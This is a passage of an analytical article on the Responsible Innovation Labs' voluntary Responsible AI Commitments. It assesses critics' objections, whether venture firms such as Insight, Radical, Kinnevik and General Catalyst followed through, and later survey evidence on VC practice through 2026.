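He had moved a long way towards his critics, at least in tone. But the first two points conflict, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in undemocratic countries can download them too. More meetings between officials and small founders might reduce the risk of capture, but they would not satisfy a critic who wanted no new rules. His distinction between governance and regulation is accurate for the text as written. He also made it to MeriTalk, describing his approach as "less about regulation" and more about self-regulation and restoring trust. In PYMNTS's account, he did not answer Howard about "ensure", say how investors would judge an audit, or propose any change to the text.

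Labenz had less at stake and made a simpler defense. He thought most of the Commitments described what a competent software company does anyway, such as considering whether a significant release will work for customers and using feedback to improve the product. He accepted that auditing and testing might be a bigger burden than some companies were used to, but argued that more testing was in a company's own interest, recalling that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a user to divorce his wife only nine months earlier.

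He also warned that the attacks would backfire. He said surveys showed that the public wanted government action on AI, and that neither party sided with big technology companies. If the industry abused people merely for publishing good practices, it would look untrustworthy, which would "bring down the heavy handed regulation". His prediction is plausible, but he inferred it from the public mood, and few voters would have seen the posts. The defeat of SB 1047 a year later was a success for investors who opposed regulation outright, but it doesn't refute him, since public resentment can take years to lead to legislation.

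Labenz's most interesting point was that if experts came to accept practices like RIL's as the standard, a company that ignored them could be easier to sue. He understood from an AI search engine's summary that US product liability law requires a manufacturer to take the care that is reasonable for experts who make similar products. If a patient were harmed by a startup's chatbot that recommends drug doses, for example, the patient's lawyers could ask why the startup had skipped red teaming when so many of its competitors did it. US courts generally treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as decisive.

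This could affect startups that never signed, and no legislator or agency would have to act. A voluntary text is more likely to acquire legal weight this way than through the licensing system critics feared. Labenz suspected that the hostility came partly from a wish to avoid liability, but none of the posts quoted in the coverage mentions it.

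## Did any signatory withdraw, and were the Commitments followed?

There are no reports of a signatory withdrawing from the Commitments, though some people in AI reportedly cancelled meetings with VCs.

In September 2023, Axios named five firms that had already signed: Bain Capital Ventures, General Catalyst, IVP, Lux Capital and Mayfield. All five were on Taneja's list at the launch seven weeks later, so none had dropped out before the final text appeared. The number of signatories roughly doubled in the three months after the launch.

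The lack of reported withdrawals doesn't prove that every signatory stayed. If ten firms had left and sixty had joined, RIL could still have reported strong growth. A firm could also have asked RIL to remove its name without announcing it, and outsiders would notice only if they compared dated copies of the full list.

Signatories also had little reason to leave. A public withdrawal would have annoyed Taneja and the Commerce Department and revived an argument that most firms probably wanted to forget. VC firms had promised only "reasonable efforts" and nobody checked on them, so a firm that lost interest could stop making the effort without withdrawing.

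### General Catalyst and its critics

General Catalyst was the signatory most exposed to the mockery, since Taneja ran the firm and chaired RIL, but it still cited its signature publicly three weeks after the launch. In *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement* (2023), given to a Senate forum on AI and national security on 6 December, Carlson called the firm "an inaugural signatory" and noted that its chief executive was RIL's chairman.

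Carlson presented the Commitments as General Catalyst's side of a bargain. She asked the government to lower the cost of computing power through research, credits and investment, and to agree on "pro-innovation and uniform regulatory schemes" with its allies. She wrote that the firm was not asking for this "without offering our own commitments and investments". This is close to Taneja's argument for signing. She also used some of the critics' vocabulary, complaining that high computing costs reward large incumbents, which have "more protectionist incentives than accelerationist incentives".

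The bad feeling between General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz continued after the launch. Kate Clark profiled Taneja for The Information under the headline "The Startup Investor Who Earned Andreessen's Ire", and wrote that his strategy had attracted "a loud chorus of jeers from his VC peers". She was referring to his general belief that profit must come with purpose, so the Commitments were probably only part of the reason for the jeers.

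In May 2026, General Catalyst posted a parody of Apple's old "Mac vs. PC" commercials on X. A tall, badly dressed man with a large bald head played "VC", and a cooler, dark-haired man played "GC". *General Catalyst posted VC rage bait and it worked, especially on a16z* (2026) describes the "VC" character as an apparent dig at Andreessen. General Catalyst evidently thought some founders would like a firm that made fun of him. The joke was about style, so it isn't evidence that General Catalyst and a16z were still arguing about AI audits.

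Carlson's statement is more useful on whether General Catalyst kept its promises, mainly because of what she left out. She told the senators that the firm's team had analyzed over a thousand companies and that the firm had led a €209 million investment in Helsing, which makes AI for defense. She didn't mention any company that General Catalyst had questioned about AI risk, persuaded to sign or turned down. Three weeks is a short time to change an investment process, but General Catalyst had helped write the Commitments and could have described the checks it already made.

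### What would count as evidence?

A startup that kept the five commitments would have audit records, red-teaming results and notes from its stakeholder forum. It might also have published a model card or a safety evaluation. A VC firm that kept its promises would probably have added questions about AI to its due diligence questionnaire, and it could name portfolio companies that signed after it encouraged them.

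Signatories are free to keep nearly all of this private, so a lack of public evidence doesn't show that they failed to follow the Commitments. The dates of public documents also matter. A questionnaire that a firm already used before signing is a sign of good practice, but the pledge didn't cause that practice.

Investors promised to encourage their portfolio companies to sign, and Carlson put General Catalyst's portfolio alone at more than 600 companies. If a tenth of them had signed, they would have made up about 60 of RIL's 100 or so signatories. About 35 signatories at launch were investors, and the other investors had portfolios of their own. Unless the true total was far above 100, the great majority of portfolio companies never signed. Many of them may not have been building AI, and investors may have encouraged founders who still declined. Even so, the Commitments did not spread through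 portfolios as RIL had hoped.

### What signatories published

The best evidence of follow-through is Insight Partners' *Environmental, Social and Governance Policy* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, a year after the launch. In an appendix on issues that often matter to software companies, Insight advises management teams to build a culture of responsibility, forecast risks and "frequently audit and test" their AI. This advice closely follows RIL's headings. Insight adds that it "may refer to" RIL's framework, "and/or other industry best practices", when it considers responsible AI.

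Under the policy, these concerns can also reach the people who make investment decisions. Insight promises to use commercially reasonable efforts to check for environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks before it completes a deal, often with outside advisors. Critical findings generally go into the memo for the committee that approves the investment, so the committee could learn that a company's software discriminated against older applicants before deciding whether to invest. After investing, Insight tries to survey its portfolio companies once a year.

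But Insight can skip steps where it is a minority investor or has limited access to a company's managers. The procedures don't apply to further investments in companies it already backs, or to any investment under $5 million. They wouldn't cover the hypothetical hiring startup, which wanted $2 million, although Insight could still choose to check it. The phrase "may refer to" also makes consulting the Protocol optional.

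Insight was also doing ESG checks long before it signed. By its own account in Amnesty International's report, it adopted its first ESG policy in 2015 and by 2023 was paying a specialist firm to examine every new investment. The Commitments seem to have added a reference text on AI to this existing process, which is a modest effect but roughly what the signing statement called for.

Radical Ventures, a Canadian VC firm that invests only in AI, published something much more detailed. *Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, introduced the firm's Responsible AI for Startups framework, which is a risk register. An investor lists the ways a company's AI could cause legal, social or technical trouble, then scores each one by likelihood and severity. The framework also suggests ways to reduce each risk. An investor looking at the hiring startup might score age bias high on both,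 then make sure that part of the $2 million would pay for testing.

The framework probably slightly predates the launch. The announcement is undated, but Morris and Rosenberg cite a paper from August 2023, and RIL's digest of 1 November 2023 lists a "VC framework for AI investing" among that week's news. Morris and Rosenberg already called Radical a signatory, which is possible because firms were signing by September. They based the framework on resources that Radical was already using in its due diligence, so Radical was doing the kind of work it had promised to do, but very likely would have done it anyway.

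Morris and Rosenberg hoped that other investors would use the framework and share redacted cases. Such cases would be far better evidence than a list of signatures, because they would show what investors asked and what they did about the answers.

Kinnevik, the Swedish investment company, is a less encouraging example. It scores its portfolio companies every year on 84 points, and it assessed 34 companies in 2023. Kinnevik's *Sustainability Report 2023*, published in April 2024, lists human rights, privacy and data protection among its examples of those points, but not AI. Its section on global frameworks names the UN Global Compact and several other standards, but not the Commitments. This is weak evidence of neglect, since the report covers 2023, which ended seven weeks after the launch. Still, an investor that already scored companies on 84 points could quite easily have added a question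 about AI audits.

RIL's own example of a startup using its material was Humanitas, which makes AI tools for nonprofits. Adams proposed a conference session with its chief executive and described it as a company that had "implemented resources from RIL's framework", but she didn't specify which resources it had used or what they had changed. RIL had good reason to pick its most enthusiastic user, so the example shows that the material was usable, but doesn't show that its use was widespread among startups.

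### Why Amnesty's scores can't settle the question

In Amnesty's survey of December 2023, Insight and General Catalyst were the only large VC funds to score above zero. Their scores are weak evidence in favor of signing, because the survey came out only a month after the Commitments were launched, and the researchers had sent their last letters to the firms on 9 November, five days before the launch.

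The scoring is also partly circular. The researchers gave both signatories a point for having a responsible investment policy because they had signed the Commitments. General Catalyst got another point, for supporting its portfolio companies, because it was working with RIL. Without those two points it would have scored 4 instead of 6. It also got a point for its checks before investing, although Amnesty International noted that the firm had disclosed nothing about them.

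Amnesty International said in its press release *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence* that leading firms had "refused to implement" basic human rights checks. Amnesty could not know this from public documents alone.

Insight would probably do better on the same questions now. In 2023 the researchers found no public policy on responsible investment. Insight's website now has one, dated December 2024, which names human rights among the possible concerns about AI. This is a change since the pledge, but only in what Insight publishes.

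### RIL after the launch

RIL doesn't seem to have published a progress report or a regular count of how many startups had signed. The resources page of its newsletter lists only three posts between the launch and June 2025, and none has a title that suggests either. The April 2024 post introduced a playbook to help startups deal with the risks of election cycles, the December 2024 post advised startups on what the US election meant for them, and the June 2025 post was called *Growth, for Good*.

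Bansal, RIL's executive director, was by then concentrating on startups' influence in Washington. He didn't mention the Commitments in *AI’s future depends on who’s at the table*, which FedScoop published shortly before the November 2024 election. He argued there that big technology companies were dominating AI policy, and calculated that more than 80% of the corporate voices at the Senate's AI forums came from them and other large enterprises.

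Bansal's article fits poorly with critics' earlier fear that RIL was preparing the way for licensing. He listed proposals for "licensing regimes" among his examples of big companies' dominance and warned that these companies' lobbying was likely to hurt startups. On regulatory capture, he sounded quite like the people who had attacked RIL a year earlier, though he still wanted policymakers to promote responsible innovation through rules, standards and transparency.

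In a podcast interview, he also acknowledged a "practice gap" in responsible innovation and blamed it largely on complex regulations and the changing political landscape, according to Literal Humans, which produces the show. That explanation is incomplete because, while complex regulation may well distract a small company, it doesn't stop a VC firm from asking a founder for an audit.

RIL was still active in 2025. The Startups and Society Initiative, which made free tools for founders, announced that it had joined forces with RIL and invited its followers to RIL's September summit. The Initiative described RIL's work as coaching, practical frameworks and community for founders, and did not mention the Commitments. It is unclear whether RIL was still recruiting signatories by then or remained active in 2026. RIL may never have formally ended the Commitments, but it had stopped giving them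 much attention.

### What changed when Trump rescinded the executive order?

In January 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, the main federal policy on AI. This left signatories' promises intact but weakened the political case for signing, because investors had less reason to fear the harsher rules that Taneja had warned about and less to gain from a show of self-regulation. No signatory is on record citing the rescission as a reason to do less, so its effect on their behavior is a guess.

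VC firms then came under some pressure from their limited partners (LPs), the institutions whose money they invest. Oliver Nixon, research lead at Reframe Venture, which works with VC firms on responsible investing, wrote in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that American LPs were asking firms directly how they managed AI risk, and were avoiding the term ESG because it had become politically awkward. Such questions are harder to satisfy than the encouragement RIL had wanted from LPs, because a firm can't answer them just by saying it signed the Commitments.

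However, many LPs would struggle to judge the answers. *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*, which Nixon and Johannes Lenhard published in ImpactAlpha in March 2025, reports on conversations with 26 of the largest institutions that invest in VC. Three-quarters saw the potential harm from data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. Only 19%, about five institutions, thought they had enough in-house expertise to develop an approach to it. The institutions tended to rely on the knowledge of the VC firms they were supposed to assess.

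### What VC firms were doing by 2026

The best figures on VC practice come from a survey of 56 VC investors that Reframe Venture ran between September 2025 and February 2026 with ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute. The researchers also interviewed 30 VC investors and LPs. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reported that 73% of respondents thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83% of those with more than five years' experience.

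Far fewer thought their own firms were good at judging those practices:

| What respondents reported | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|
| Responsible companies are more likely to succeed financially | 73% |
| Their firm has enough in-house expertise on responsible AI | 27% |
| Their firm is "good" at assessing AI risk | 14% |

The last figure is only about eight people. By contrast, 74% were confident about ESG in general, according to ImpactAlpha.

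By 2026, most of these investors accepted RIL's business case, but few thought their firms had the skills to act on it. They probably needed expertise more than persuasion, which favors practical guides like the Protocol over reliance on pledges. Nixon also reported that large companies were demanding more evidence of reliability before they bought AI products. If so, a startup may have to test its product to win customers, regardless of what its investors have signed.

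The survey's organizers promote responsible AI and met many of the investors through their own events, so the respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most VCs. The researchers relied on investors' opinions of their own firms and did not separate RIL's signatories from other respondents. There are no comparable figures from 2023, so the survey can't show whether practice had improved since the launch.

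It does suggest that RIL's work had not become standard. In December 2025 the same three organizations released a due diligence toolkit, which Fehlinger called "the first practical framework specifically designed for venture capital investment processes". Radical had published a framework for that purpose about two years earlier, and RIL had written its Protocol for startups and their investors. The organizations were promoting their own toolkit, so the claim deserves some skepticism. But they had spent months discussing responsible AI with more than 200 VC funds, and the claim would have been odd if many of those funds had been using RIL's guide.
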